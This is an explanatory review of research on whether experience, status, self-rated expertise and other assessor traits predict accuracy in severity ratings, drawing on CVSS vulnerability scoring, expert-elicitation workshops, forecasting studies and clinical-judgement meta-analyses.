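# Which assessor traits predict accuracy in expert severity ratings of risks

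## What it means for a severity rating to be accurate

A severity rating is a judgement of how bad the harm would be if a risk materialised. Hospitals, software companies, regulators and research institutes use these ratings to decide which risks to address first. The assessor is the person who gives the rating or, in some recent work, a computer model. Institutions usually pick assessors for their seniority, reputation or job title, assuming that such people judge severity better. Researchers in psychology, medicine and computer security have tested that assumption by comparing ratings with some standard of correctness and seeing which traits went with smaller errors.

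Any test of a severity rating's accuracy depends on the standard the rating is compared with. Researchers can compare a triage nurse's rating with what later happened to the patient. They cannot do the same for a catastrophe that has never occurred, and for many hazards the best available standard is the opinion of another group of experts.

### Severity, likelihood and risk

Risk has two components: severity, which is how bad the harm would be, and likelihood, which is the chance that it happens. In the simplest case, people who manage risk combine them by multiplying a probability by a loss. A flaw that would let an attacker take over a hospital's computers is severe even if no attacker ever finds it. An assessor who rates it lower because nobody would bother to exploit it is judging likelihood, and a researcher who asked about severity will count the rating as an error.

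Software security has unusually explicit rules for rating severity. The industry standard, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), turns answers to a fixed set of questions about a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) owns the standard, and a committee of practitioners, the CVSS Special Interest Group, maintains it. INCIBE-CERT, part of Spain's cybersecurity institute, explains in *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities* that a CVSS score measures severity and must not be the only tool for assessing risk.

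In *Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments*, Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues (2020) point out that the payment-card industry requires merchants to use software with no flaws that score above 4 for severity, a threshold they call arbitrary. In practice, an assessor's error of one or two points can therefore determine whether a company has to act, regardless of how likely an attack is.

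### How CVSS turns answers into a score

An assessor using version 3 of CVSS answers eight questions, called the base metrics, about the flaw itself. Each answer except the one on scope has a numerical value.

| Base metric | What the assessor decides | Answers and their values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How remote the attacker can be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
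| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | What access rights the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction | Whether somebody else has to do something, such as open a file | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the damage spreads beyond the security authority of the flawed component | Unchanged or changed |
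| Confidentiality, integrity, availability | How much secrecy, trustworthiness and access the victim loses (three separate answers) | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* gives the formula. When scope is unchanged, it runs as follows:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − Confidentiality) × (1 − Integrity) × (1 − Availability)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × Attack vector × Attack complexity × Privileges required × User interaction

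Base score = Impact + Exploitability, with a ceiling of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

If the impact is zero, the score is zero. If the scope is changed, the formula uses different constants, higher values for the "low" and "high" privileges answers, and a term raised to the fifteenth power. The specification then rates scores as low (0.1 to 3.9), medium (4.0 to 6.9), high (7.0 to 8.9) or critical (9.0 to 10.0).

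The formula determines how much a wrong answer changes the score. Exploitability is a product, so one wrong answer scales the whole term up or down. Each additional loss adds less to impact, so a single high loss contributes 3.6 points but three together contribute only 5.9. Four of the eight questions concern how easy the attack is, so a CVSS score does not measure harm alone. Ease of attack is a property of the flaw and differs from the likelihood that somebody will attack, though the two are related.

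FIRST has since issued version 4.0. Version 3 was still the most widely used in 2025, and the scores below follow it.

### One flaw and four ratings

CVE-2010-3974 is a flaw in the fax cover page editor in several versions of Microsoft Windows. An attacker who gets someone to open a specially made cover-page file can run code on that person's machine. Allodi and colleagues had students and security professionals score the same set of flaws. For this one, they print the answers of one randomly chosen member of each group beside those of the CVSS Special Interest Group. They left scope out of the experiment because even the designers of CVSS have trouble settling it. The scores in this table assume that scope is unchanged.

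| Assessor | Attack vector | Complexity | Privileges | User interaction | Three impact metrics | Exploitability | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special Interest Group | Local | Low | None | Required | All high | 1.83 | 5.87 | 7.8 (high) |
| Security student | Local | Low | Low | Required | All high | 1.34 | 5.87 | 7.3 (high) |
| Security professional | Local | Low | None | None | All high | 2.52 | 5.87 | 8.4 (high) |
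| Computer science student | Network | High | Low | None | All low | 1.62 | 3.37 | 5.0 (medium) |

For the group's own answers, impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87 and exploitability is 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.83. The sum is 7.71, which rounds up to 7.8. (With scope changed, the same answers would score 8.6.)

The security student made one mistake, deciding that the attacker needs some privileges. This replaced 0.85 with 0.62 in the product, which lowered the sum to 7.21 and the score to 7.3. The professional also made one mistake, overlooking that a user must open the file. This replaced 0.62 with 0.85, which raised the sum to 8.39 and the score to 8.4. An assessor who made both mistakes would swap the two numbers, leaving the product unchanged, and would get the correct score of 7.8 from two wrong answers.

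Something similar happened to the computer science student, who got all seven answers wrong. Choosing "network" and "no user interaction" raised the exploitability score, while choosing "high complexity" and "low privileges" lowered it, so the result, 1.62, was close to the group's 1.83. The three impact answers caused nearly all of the shortfall. With those correct, the student would have scored the flaw at 7.5, in the correct band. A single mistake can also change the band. Answering "high" privileges instead of "none", with everything else correct, gives 6.5, a medium rating.

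A researcher therefore has to choose how to measure error. Allodi and colleagues count wrong metrics, and on that measure the security student and the professional tie at one error each. Measured by distance from the group's score, the student is off by 0.5 points and the professional by 0.6. If only the severity band matters, neither made a mistake. The assessor whose two errors cancel out would rank last of the three by number of wrong metrics and first by distance.

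The answers counted as "correct" changed between versions 2 and 3 of CVSS. Intruder's *CVE-2010-3974* (2011), a page in a vulnerability database, lists the flaw under version 2 as a network attack with high complexity and a score of 7.6. The computer science student lost marks for giving those same two answers, network and high complexity, under version 3. Version 2 had no separate question about user interaction, and assessors counted the need to trick a user as part of complexity. The public description of the flaw also mentions "remote attackers", so a newcomer to version 3 had some reason to answer "network".

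Likelihood is also separate from severity. OpenCVE's *CVE-2010-3974* (2011) lists a 39.2 per cent estimated chance of exploitation for this flaw and no entry in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, but neither fact affects the 7.8 rating.

### Accuracy, consistency and confidence

A severity rating is accurate to the extent that it agrees with a benchmark independent of the assessor. Some studies use a reference rating, which researchers treat as correct and which usually comes from a standards group or an expert panel. Others use a later outcome, such as a patient's death or an attack on a computer system.

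Ratings are consistent when different assessors rate the same case alike, or when one assessor rates it the same way on two occasions. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) asked 59 CVSS users to score the same flaws again nine months after a first survey, and 68 per cent of the users changed their severity ratings. If someone puts an unchanged flaw in two different severity bands, at least one of the ratings must be wrong. We can tell this without knowing the correct rating, though the disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong. Consistent ratings can also be wrong, because assessors who all misread a description in the same way will agree.

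Confidence is an assessor's own judgment of their accuracy, and researchers have to ask for it separately. On the fax flaw, the computer science student, who got seven answers wrong, and the professional, who got one wrong, both reported being confident. The security student left the confidence question blank. Three people are too few to establish a pattern, but a manager who relied on stated confidence could not have told which of the first two was more accurate.

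### Reference ratings and where they come from

The reference ratings in CVSS research have a weaker basis than their decimal points and official formula suggest. In a draft study of the formula, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2022) stated that ground truth for CVSS "has not been available" and that the maintainers rely on expert opinion instead.

*Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) describes how the maintainers arrived at the formula in 2014 and 2015. Committee members took a set of real flaws, answered the base metrics for each, and labelled each with one of five severity levels. They then hired mathematicians to find an equation that would score every flaw within the band for its label. No equation did so for all of them. FIRST explains that fixing one misfit caused worse ones elsewhere,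 and the committee settled on an "acceptable deviation" of half a point, so a flaw labelled high may score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3. The specification gives no reason for the equation's constants or its fifteenth power, because the mathematicians chose them to fit the labels.

Mell and colleagues tested how well the CVSS equation matches the expert opinion behind it. They took the 66 combinations of answers that covered 90 per cent of the flaws scored under version 3.1 in the US national database at the start of 2021. Twelve members of the Special Interest Group compared these combinations in pairs, rating one against the other on a five-point scale from much less severe to much more severe, with equal as the midpoint. The researchers told them to use their own judgement and ignore the existing scores. The task took three and a half hours on average. The researchers then merged the twelve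 rankings with a voting procedure, constructed a set of scores that followed the merged ranking while staying as close as possible to the CVSS scores, and measured the remaining difference between the two sets.

The gap was small: 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. Of the 66 combinations, 65 fell in the same severity band either way. The remaining one scored 6.8 under CVSS and 7.2 under the experts' ranking. On the specification's own measure, the deviation came to 0.20, well inside the permitted 0.5. (That measure is the distance from a score to the edge of the band it belongs in. It does not mean that every CVSS score is correct to within half a point, although Allodi and colleagues treat half a point as the tolerance for an individual score.)

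Two of the twelve rankings show how consistency differs from correctness. One expert's ranking was consistent but reversed, because the expert had used the tool backwards throughout. It differed from the others' rankings on 82.1 per cent of pairs before the researchers noticed the mistake, and on 25.8 per cent once the order was corrected. Another expert, who had finished in 43 minutes, offered to repeat the exercise with more care. The new ranking differed from the old one on 27.9 per cent of pairs, more than the average disagreement between two different experts (22.5 per cent).

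The study supports only the limited claim that the equation is a good summary of what its maintainers think. The method favored even this result, because the researchers looked for the set of scores closest to CVSS among all those that fitted the ranking. They did not test the other 2,430 combinations that produce a score above zero. The twelve experts belong to the committee that owns the equation and are co-authors of the report. More importantly, nobody compared the scores with the damage the flaws had done.

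An assessor who does well against a CVSS reference rating has thus shown an ability to reason as the committee does. This ability is valuable because the committee pools the experience of many organisations, and because a company that needs its analysts to apply a common standard has good reason to want people who apply it as the committee would. There is also a fairly clear right answer for the narrower metrics, such as whether a user has to open a file. But comparison with a reference rating cannot reveal a mistake that the whole committee shares, and an assessor who notices something the committee missed will be scored as less accurate.

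### Later outcomes

Judging accuracy by outcomes avoids that circularity, if the outcomes are of the right kind. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, compared four systems for ranking flaws, using 600 that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. The systems were CVSS, a decision tree for choosing how fast to act, a machine-learning index of exploitability, and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw within 30 days.

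The systems hardly agreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was between −0.01 and 0.03 for every pair of systems. Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four. The low agreement is weaker evidence of inaccuracy than it seems, because the systems measure different things. A flaw that could do great damage but attracts no attackers should get a high severity score and a low 30-day forecast. The forecasts also cluster near zero while CVSS scores cluster near the top of their scale, so sorting both into equal bins almost guarantees a mismatch.

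As an outside check, the researchers used the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which contained 13 of the 600. CVSS had scored 12 of the 13 at 7 or higher, but this is less impressive because more than half of all 600 flaws fell in the top three CVSS bins. The forecasting system had put nine of the 13 below 10 per cent and one above 70 per cent, and had no score for the other three. With only 13 cases, a handful of different attacks would have changed either result.

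Exploitation is a doubtful test of severity. Koscinski and colleagues argue that all 13 flaws should have scored above 9 on CVSS because attackers were using them. That does not follow under CVSS's own definition of severity, since attackers often use modest flaws that happen to be convenient. In the same paper, the researchers warn practitioners against treating severity and likelihood of exploitation as interchangeable.

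Exploitation is also an incomplete measure of severity. The catalogue records that an attack took place but not how much it harmed the victim, and it misses attacks that nobody detected. Ratings can also change the outcomes used to check them. If a flaw scores 9.8 and every company repairs it within a day, attackers may never exploit it, and the score will look like a false alarm. Koscinski and colleagues consider the lack of comprehensive data on true severity a significant barrier to progress and call for records of the actual impact on affected organisations. Until such records exist, studies of CVSS accuracy mostly measure how close ratings are to a committee's opinion, so a trait that "predicts accuracy" in these studies predicts closeness to that opinion.

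### The traits and how researchers measure them

Besides a standard of correctness, a study needs a measure of each trait, and the choice of measure can affect whether the trait appears to predict accuracy.

| Trait | Usual measure |
|---|---|
| Years of experience | A question about time spent in the job or field |
| Status | Job title, publications, honours, or a ranking by colleagues |
| Self-rated expertise | The assessor picks a level, such as novice, knowledgeable or expert |
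| Tested knowledge | Marks on questions with known answers |
| Education | Highest degree, or the courses a person has taken |
| Skill mix | Which separate competences one person has, or a panel has between its members |
| Reasoning style | Questionnaires about open-mindedness, or puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong |

Most of these traits are indirect measures of skill at rating severity. Years in a job measure exposure, not what the person learned from it. Status depends partly on what colleagues believe about someone's judgement, so it can reflect a reputation for accuracy that nobody has checked. Tested knowledge comes closest to measuring the skill, but only if the test questions resemble the rating task.

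Studies also use the same word for different measurements. Allodi and colleagues counted a student as having a skill if the student's degree included the corresponding course, but used self-ratings for professionals. Because the students took part anonymously, the researchers had no grades and could not distinguish students who had done well in a course from those who had only attended. Few professionals called themselves experts in anything, so the researchers merged the upper self-rating levels and compared novices with everyone else.

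Assessor traits are also correlated. People with longer careers tend to have higher status and to rate themselves more highly, and people who know network security usually know system security too. Allodi and colleagues had to drop education, earlier scoring experience and two kinds of technical knowledge from one analysis because these overlapped too much with the remaining traits. Part of the effect a study reports for one trait may therefore come from another that the researchers removed or never measured.

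### Reading an odds ratio

Researchers often express the link between a trait and errors as an odds ratio. The odds of an error are the probability of making it divided by the probability of not making it. If assessors without security training get a certain metric wrong 40 per cent of the time, their odds of an error are 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67. An odds ratio of 0.5 for training means that trained assessors have half those odds, or 0.33. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability, so trained assessors would err 0.33 / 1.33, or 25 per cent, of the time. Reading the ratio as "half as likely to err" would wrongly give 20 per cent, and the discrepancy grows as errors become more common.

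A ratio below 1 means fewer errors and a ratio above 1 means more. For a trait measured in years, the ratio applies to each additional year, so a ratio of 0.9 compounds to 0.59 over five years. If an estimate's confidence interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect.

### What limits an assessor's accuracy

An odds ratio can show that a trait goes with fewer errors without showing why. The lens model, which grew out of the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, separates the possible reasons. It starts from information cues, the pieces of a case description that bear on the rating, such as the attacker's position or the type of flaw. Accuracy in this model is the correlation, across many cases, between an assessor's ratings and the correct values:

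Accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

A researcher obtains the terms by fitting two linear regressions on the same cues. One predicts the correct values, and its multiple correlation, Re, measures how far the available cues determine those values. The other predicts the assessor's ratings, and its multiple correlation, Rs, measures how consistently the assessor applies a rule to the cues. G, the correlation between the two sets of predictions, represents the assessor's knowledge. It is high when the assessor weights the cues in the way that predicts the correct values. C is the correlation between the residuals, which are what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is positive when the assessor picks up on something real that the linear rules miss, and it is often small enough to ignore in a first calculation.

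If an assessor has good knowledge (G = 0.9) but applies it erratically (Rs = 0.6), and the case description is fairly informative (Re = 0.7), accuracy without the residual term is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.38. Raising the assessor's consistency (Rs) to 0.9 would increase accuracy to 0.57, while perfecting their knowledge instead would increase it only to 0.42. With Re at 0.7, even an assessor with perfect knowledge and consistency would reach only 0.7. Raising the linear part of accuracy further would require a better case description.

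Different traits could affect different terms. A long career might make an assessor more consistent, raising Rs, without correcting mistaken beliefs about which cues matter, leaving G unchanged. A course on attack techniques might raise G but not Rs. A study that reports only overall accuracy cannot distinguish these effects, and it may find no effect of experience because its risk descriptions contained too little information for anyone to rate accurately.

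The model assumes that judgements are numerical and depend roughly linearly on the cues. CVSS fits these assumptions imperfectly because it uses categories and multiplies four terms together. If an assessor applied a non-linear rule with complete consistency, Rs would understate that consistency, because the regression would treat part of the rule as noise.

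## Scientists tested against their reputation and seniority

In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested what they call the social expectation hypothesis, the common belief that experts with more experience, better qualifications and higher standing give better advice. At six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, they collected colleagues' opinions of each scientist and tested the scientists on questions with known answers, to see whether reputation goes with accurate judgement.

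### The workshops and the questions

The workshops took place between February and December 2010, and 123 people gave answers. They worked in medicine, epidemiology, veterinary science, biosecurity, ecology and conservation. The organisers had chosen them for relevant training and experience, but in every group the reported years of relevant experience ranged from zero to at least 37.

Participants recorded their qualifications, years of experience and publications on a form, then introduced themselves to the group. Each person then privately rated everyone in the room, themselves included, from 0 (no expertise) to 10 (highly expert), based on how well they expected that person to answer test questions about the meeting's topic. The study measures status by peer rating, which is the average score a person received from the others.

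The test consisted of five to ten factual questions. The researchers took the correct answers from regulatory databases, unpublished experimental results, and similar sources. For each question, participants gave the lowest and highest realistic values, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contained the true value. They answered alone, saw the whole group's answers, discussed the differences with a facilitator, and then answered again alone.

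Only the best guess counted towards accuracy. Because the questions used different units, the researchers first rescaled every answer to run from 0 to 1:

Rescaled value = (estimate − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Error = average over questions of |log₁₀[(rescaled truth + 1) / (rescaled estimate + 1)]|

"Lowest" and "highest" refer to the group's estimates and the true value taken together. A perfect score is 0, and the worst possible score on one question is about 0.30. Suppose the true number of infected farms is 40 and the group's answers run from 20 to 120. The true number rescales to 0.2, a guess of 70 rescales to 0.5, and the error of that guess is log₁₀(1.5/1.2), or 0.097.

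The rescaling stops one huge miss from dominating a person's average, but it also means that a question with one extreme answer does little to distinguish the rest of the group. If somebody else in the group had answered 1,020, the error for the guess of 70 would fall to 0.013, and everyone with a sensible answer would look almost equally accurate. With only five to ten questions in total, there were few other questions to tell them apart.

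### Regard and accuracy

Participants agreed closely about who the experts were. Self-ratings and peer ratings correlated at 0.85 across all the workshops, and at 0.67 to 0.94 within single groups. People rated themselves slightly lower than their colleagues did, but the gap narrowed as status rose. The table gives the correlations for each group. In the last two columns, a negative number means that better-regarded people were more accurate.

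| Workshop (participants) | Self-rating and peer rating | Years and peer rating | Publications and peer rating | Qualifications and peer rating | Peer rating and error, first answers | Peer rating and error, second answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine (21) | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.56 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| Animal and plant biosecurity (24) | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
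| Frog biology (13) | 0.85 | 0.51 | −0.12 | 0.02 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| Public health and medicine (25) | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Risk analysis and biosecurity (20) | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Weed ecology (14 of 20) | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.07 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

In every group, members with more years of experience tended to receive higher peer ratings. Publications and qualifications were less consistently associated with higher ratings. The correlations between peer rating and error are much weaker, and none of the twelve is statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues conclude that only testing, not peer status, can identify the accurate members of a group.

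They extend this conclusion to years of experience, publications and qualifications, but the extension is weaker than it looks because they print correlations with error only for the peer rating. In the first workshop, peer rating correlated at 0.55 with years of experience and at −0.39 with error, so the correlation between years and error could be anywhere from −0.98 to 0.55. Self-ratings probably did not predict accuracy much better than peer ratings, since the two were so similar in most groups.

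### Why colleagues can agree and still be wrong

This close agreement is weaker evidence that the raters knew something than it would normally be, because most participants in the first and fifth workshops did not know each other. They based their ratings on introductions of about a minute that covered experience, track record and qualifications. The raters all heard the same credentials and drew similar conclusions from them, and the person being rated had the same credentials in mind. In lens model terms, the raters applied one rule consistently to the same cues, and the rule had little to do with test scores. Averaging over a dozen or more colleagues also cancels out individual whims, so a peer rating would be stable even if each rater were largely guessing.

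Colleagues could correct a mistaken reputation if they regularly saw one another's answers scored, but in most sciences they seldom do. Weather forecasters are an exception, because their predictions carry their names and can be checked within a few days. Without such feedback, even long practice may not help. Larrick and Feiler note in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. They also warn against judging expertise by the quality of someone's reasoning, since an astrologer's reasoning can be consistent and eloquent but unrelated to performance.

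### How much the workshops could detect

The groups were small, and in a group of 20 a correlation has to reach 0.444 to be significant. The −0.441 among the risk analysts just missed. A group of that size would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.4 more often than not. Nine of the twelve correlations are negative, as the social expectation hypothesis predicts. The combined correlation across the six groups, weighted by group size, is about −0.19 for the first answers and −0.18 for the second, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −0.37 to just above zero. At −0.19, peer rating would account for less than 4 per cent of the variation in error. The results therefore rule out a strong link between regard and accuracy, but not a modest one.

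Short tests weaken correlations too, because a score based on five questions depends a lot on luck. If we assume that stable differences in skill account for 40 per cent of the variation in scores, an observed correlation of −0.19 would correspond to a true one of about −0.30.

Another possible reason for the weak result is restriction of range. A trait cannot predict much among people who hardly differ in it. In the frog biology workshop, for example, everyone had a relevant postgraduate degree, so qualifications could not separate them. A standard correction shows how much this can matter:

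r in the wider population = r × k / √(1 + r² × (k² − 1))

Here r is the correlation in the restricted group, and k is how many times more widely the trait varies in the wider population. If r is 0.19 and k is 2, the corrected correlation is 0.36. The correction assumes that the trait and accuracy are related in the same way outside the group as inside it.

This objection is weaker for the workshops, whose members ranged from newcomers to people with four or five decades of experience, and from no publications to 270. It also matters less in practice, because an institution choosing among qualified candidates faces the same restricted range and needs to know whether reputation predicts which of them will be more accurate.

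A more serious limitation for severity ratings is that the workshops tested only how well people estimate quantities. Someone who rates the severity of a crop disease has to estimate how much of the harvest it would destroy, but also has to decide how bad that loss would be, which the workshops did not test. Reputation might look more useful in studies that compare ratings with a committee's opinion. Senior people may think like the committee because they trained with its members or sit on it.

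### What discussion changed

Average error fell between the first and second answers in all six workshops. Among the frog biologists, discussion also changed who did well. Before it, the better-regarded members were slightly less accurate than the others (r = 0.19). Afterwards they were more accurate (r = −0.47), mainly because several of the most experienced people improved substantially after the group clarified the questions and they heard other opinions. With 13 people, a few revised answers were enough to reverse the correlation, but it is plausible that some experts know the facts and misread the question.

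The average of each group's second answers was about as accurate as the answers of its best-regarded member, or more accurate. The risk analysis workshop was a partial exception, since its best-regarded member was the second most accurate participant and slightly beat the average. This comparison favours the group because Burgman and colleagues compared the average after discussion with the best-regarded member's answers before it. The study also had no group that answered twice without discussion, so part of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions again.

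### Later tests

The closest replication, by an overlapping team, is *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018). The team asked 76 people to predict measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as starfish density and water temperature, before anyone had taken them. They could later score 13 of the 14 questions, and they used the same error formula. Neither years of experience nor self-rated knowledge predicted accuracy in a person's own subject. The rank correlations between self-rating and error ranged from −0.01 to −0.17, and none was significant. Some of these tests were very weak, because accuracy on coral reefs and on starfish was measured with only one question each.

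Hemming and colleagues also asked participants to name three experts and three "novices", people who might have some insight but whom others would not consider experts. Only 13 of the nominated experts and six of the novices took part, too few to show a difference, though the novices may have been slightly less accurate. The most accurate participants had received no nominations. The clearest difference was between men and women. Women were somewhat more accurate, and their ranges, standardised to 80 per cent confidence, contained the truth 81 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for men. Participants had nominated 85 men and 37 women as experts. The researchers compared many characteristics, so the difference could be a chance result, but it does not support nominating more men than women. After discussion, 36 of the 44 people who revised a best guess became more accurate overall,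 though again there was no control group.

*Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2017) reports a larger test with academic economists and psychologists. Nearly 10,000 online workers pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes under 18 incentives, such as a bonus or a comparison with other workers. The researchers showed 208 academics the results for three incentives and asked them to predict the other 15. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and the least-cited third of the academics did best. Having published on a particular incentive did not help either, and the data were precise enough to rule out an improvement of more than about 5 per cent of the average error. The academics had expected their most-cited colleagues to do better than average.

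A single button-pressing task is a narrow basis for a general claim, but a much broader collection of forecasts gave similar results. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Expertise in a project's field did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

Two studies found that some form of standing or specialist knowledge did help. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, collected forecasts about the first six repeats of published cancer experiments. Researchers with a higher h-index, which combines how many papers someone has published with how often those papers are cited, were more accurate, while those with more expertise on the specific topic were less accurate. But none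 of the five repeats with results succeeded, so the most accurate forecasters were those who gave the lowest probabilities, and we can't tell from this study whether they had good judgement or were just generally sceptical.

The other exception, which is harder to dismiss, comes from the two forecasting tournaments described in *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*. Teams of social scientists predicted monthly trends for up to a year. On average they did no better than simple statistical models or the combined forecast of 802 members of the public, but teams with expertise in the subject were more accurate than teams without it. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, having published on the topic helped, but confidence in one's own expertise did not. The forecasters had past data on the trend they were predicting, which specialists may be better at interpreting.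 Participants in the workshops and the button-pressing study had less information to work from.

Among experts, reputation and seniority are at best weak predictors of accuracy. Publications on the exact subject may help predict it in some tasks.

### Experts and laypeople

Laypeople would not necessarily do as well. Burgman and colleagues tested none, and they cite earlier research in which experts generally gave better estimates than the public within their own fields. In a German study, *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues (2026) asked 127 economics professors and about 1,000 members of the public what share of people in a survey had supported higher school spending. The true figure was 77 per cent. The professors' average prediction was 65 per cent and the public's was 47. Among the professors, specialising in the economics of education made little difference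 to accuracy.

DellaVigna and Pope found that online workers predicted scores less accurately than academics but ranked the 15 incentives about equally well. The workers missed the true scores by 272 points on average, against 175 for the academics, while the average rank correlation was around 0.4 in both groups. The workers' forecasts were too low overall. If severity ratings behave in the same way, laypeople might be able to help a company decide which flaws to repair first. They would be a poor choice for deciding whether a flaw scores above 4, the limit in the payment-card rules, because that requires an accurate score and not just the right order.

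## Experience and accuracy among clinicians and triage nurses

Burgman and colleagues showed that scientists with more years of experience were more highly regarded, but they did not report a correlation between experience and error. Much more evidence on that question exists in medicine, where researchers have compared the experience of thousands of clinicians with the accuracy of their judgements. Some of this research covers emergency triage, in which a nurse rates how urgently a patient needs care, a task similar to rating severity.

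### Small gains in mental health

*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) pooled 75 studies from 1970 to 1996 with 4,607 clinicians. It counted both clinical practice and education as experience. Accuracy meant correctly judging a patient's diagnosis, prognosis or treatment, or psychological matters such as personality and choice of career.

More experienced clinicians were more accurate, but only by d = 0.12. Cohen's d is the difference between the averages of two groups, divided by the standard deviation within them. If accuracy is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, the chance that a random member of the more experienced group is more accurate than a random member of the other is:

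Probability = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d = 0.12, the result is Φ(0.085), or 0.53. A manager who always picked the more experienced of two clinicians would get the more accurate one about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 times by coin toss.

A follow-up analysis of studies from 1997 to 2010, covering 6,685 clinicians, found an effect of d = 0.16 (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.26). At that effect size, a more experienced clinician would be more accurate than a less experienced one about 55 times in 100 (interval 51 to 57). The two analyses covered different periods, and training programmes had changed between them, so the effect is probably real, though small.

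Spengler and colleagues describe their result as an increase of almost 13 per cent in accuracy, which makes the effect sound larger. They probably converted d into a correlation of 0.06 and expressed that as success rates of 53 and 47 per cent, because 53 is almost 13 per cent larger than 47. The figure does not mean that experienced clinicians get 13 more cases right in every hundred.

Many of the studies compared people who all had some training, and this restriction of range may hide part of the benefit of experience. One of the largest effects in the first analysis, d = 1.71, came from Lambert and Wertheimer's 1988 comparison of people with no clinical experience and people with a lot. With an effect of that size, the experienced person would be more accurate than the inexperienced one 89 times in 100. This is only one study, but its result is what we would expect if people learn most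 at the beginning.

Confidence may be a slightly better guide than experience. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) combined 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians and found a correlation of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy (interval 0.06 to 0.24). If both are normally distributed, the more confident of two clinicians would be the more accurate about 55 times in 100. The correlation was weakest when clinicians made repeated judgements, and stronger when they worked from written material or judged common problems. Small studies with weak or negative results were over-represented among published studies, so the true correlation may be slightly higher.

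Experience may add so little partly because clinicians apply what they know inconsistently. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes an experiment in which Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic from personality-test profiles. Goldberg fitted a regression to each clinician's answers, then compared its accuracy with the clinician's on new cases. The regression was almost always more accurate, and its only advantage was that it weighted the cues the same way every time. More years of practice do not necessarily make a clinician more consistent.

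### Years in practice and quality of care

Among physicians, experience is more often linked to worse performance. *Systematic Review* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) covers 62 evaluations of how doctors' knowledge or quality of care varied with age or years since qualifying, treating the two as interchangeable. In 45 of these, older or longer-qualified doctors did worse on some or all of the measures. Thirteen evaluations found no relation, two found that performance peaked and then declined, and two found that it improved on at least one measure.

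| What the studies measured | Evaluations | Worse with more years, on some or all measures |
|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 12 | 12 |
| Following standards for diagnosis, screening and prevention | 24 | 15 |
| Following standards for treatment | 19 | 14 |
| What happened to patients | 7 | 4 |

Chance cannot explain a count this lopsided. If years of experience made no difference and each evaluation included a single test at the usual significance threshold, one or two of the 62 would show a significant decline. Selective publication could have inflated the count, because a study that records age among many other traits may not report it when it has no significant effect. The count also doesn't measure how large the declines were.

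Choudhry and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that doctors acquire a "toolkit" during training and do not regularly update it. For example, in a survey by Ayanian and colleagues of 1,211 doctors who treated heart attacks, those under 40 were more likely to believe in treatments that trials had shown to save lives, such as aspirin and clot-dissolving drugs, and less likely to believe in preventive lidocaine, which trials had discredited. An older doctor who remembered everything from medical school could still do worse on such a survey because the correct answers had changed.

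The strongest study of patients' outcomes, by Norcini and colleagues, covered 39,007 people admitted to hospital with heart attacks and the 4,546 doctors who treated them. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the doctor's specialty and the number of patients seen, mortality rose by 0.5 per cent for each year since the doctor graduated. If this is a relative increase, it compounds to about 10 per cent over 20 years. But the standard error was 0.27 per cent, so a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from roughly zero to 1 per cent a year.

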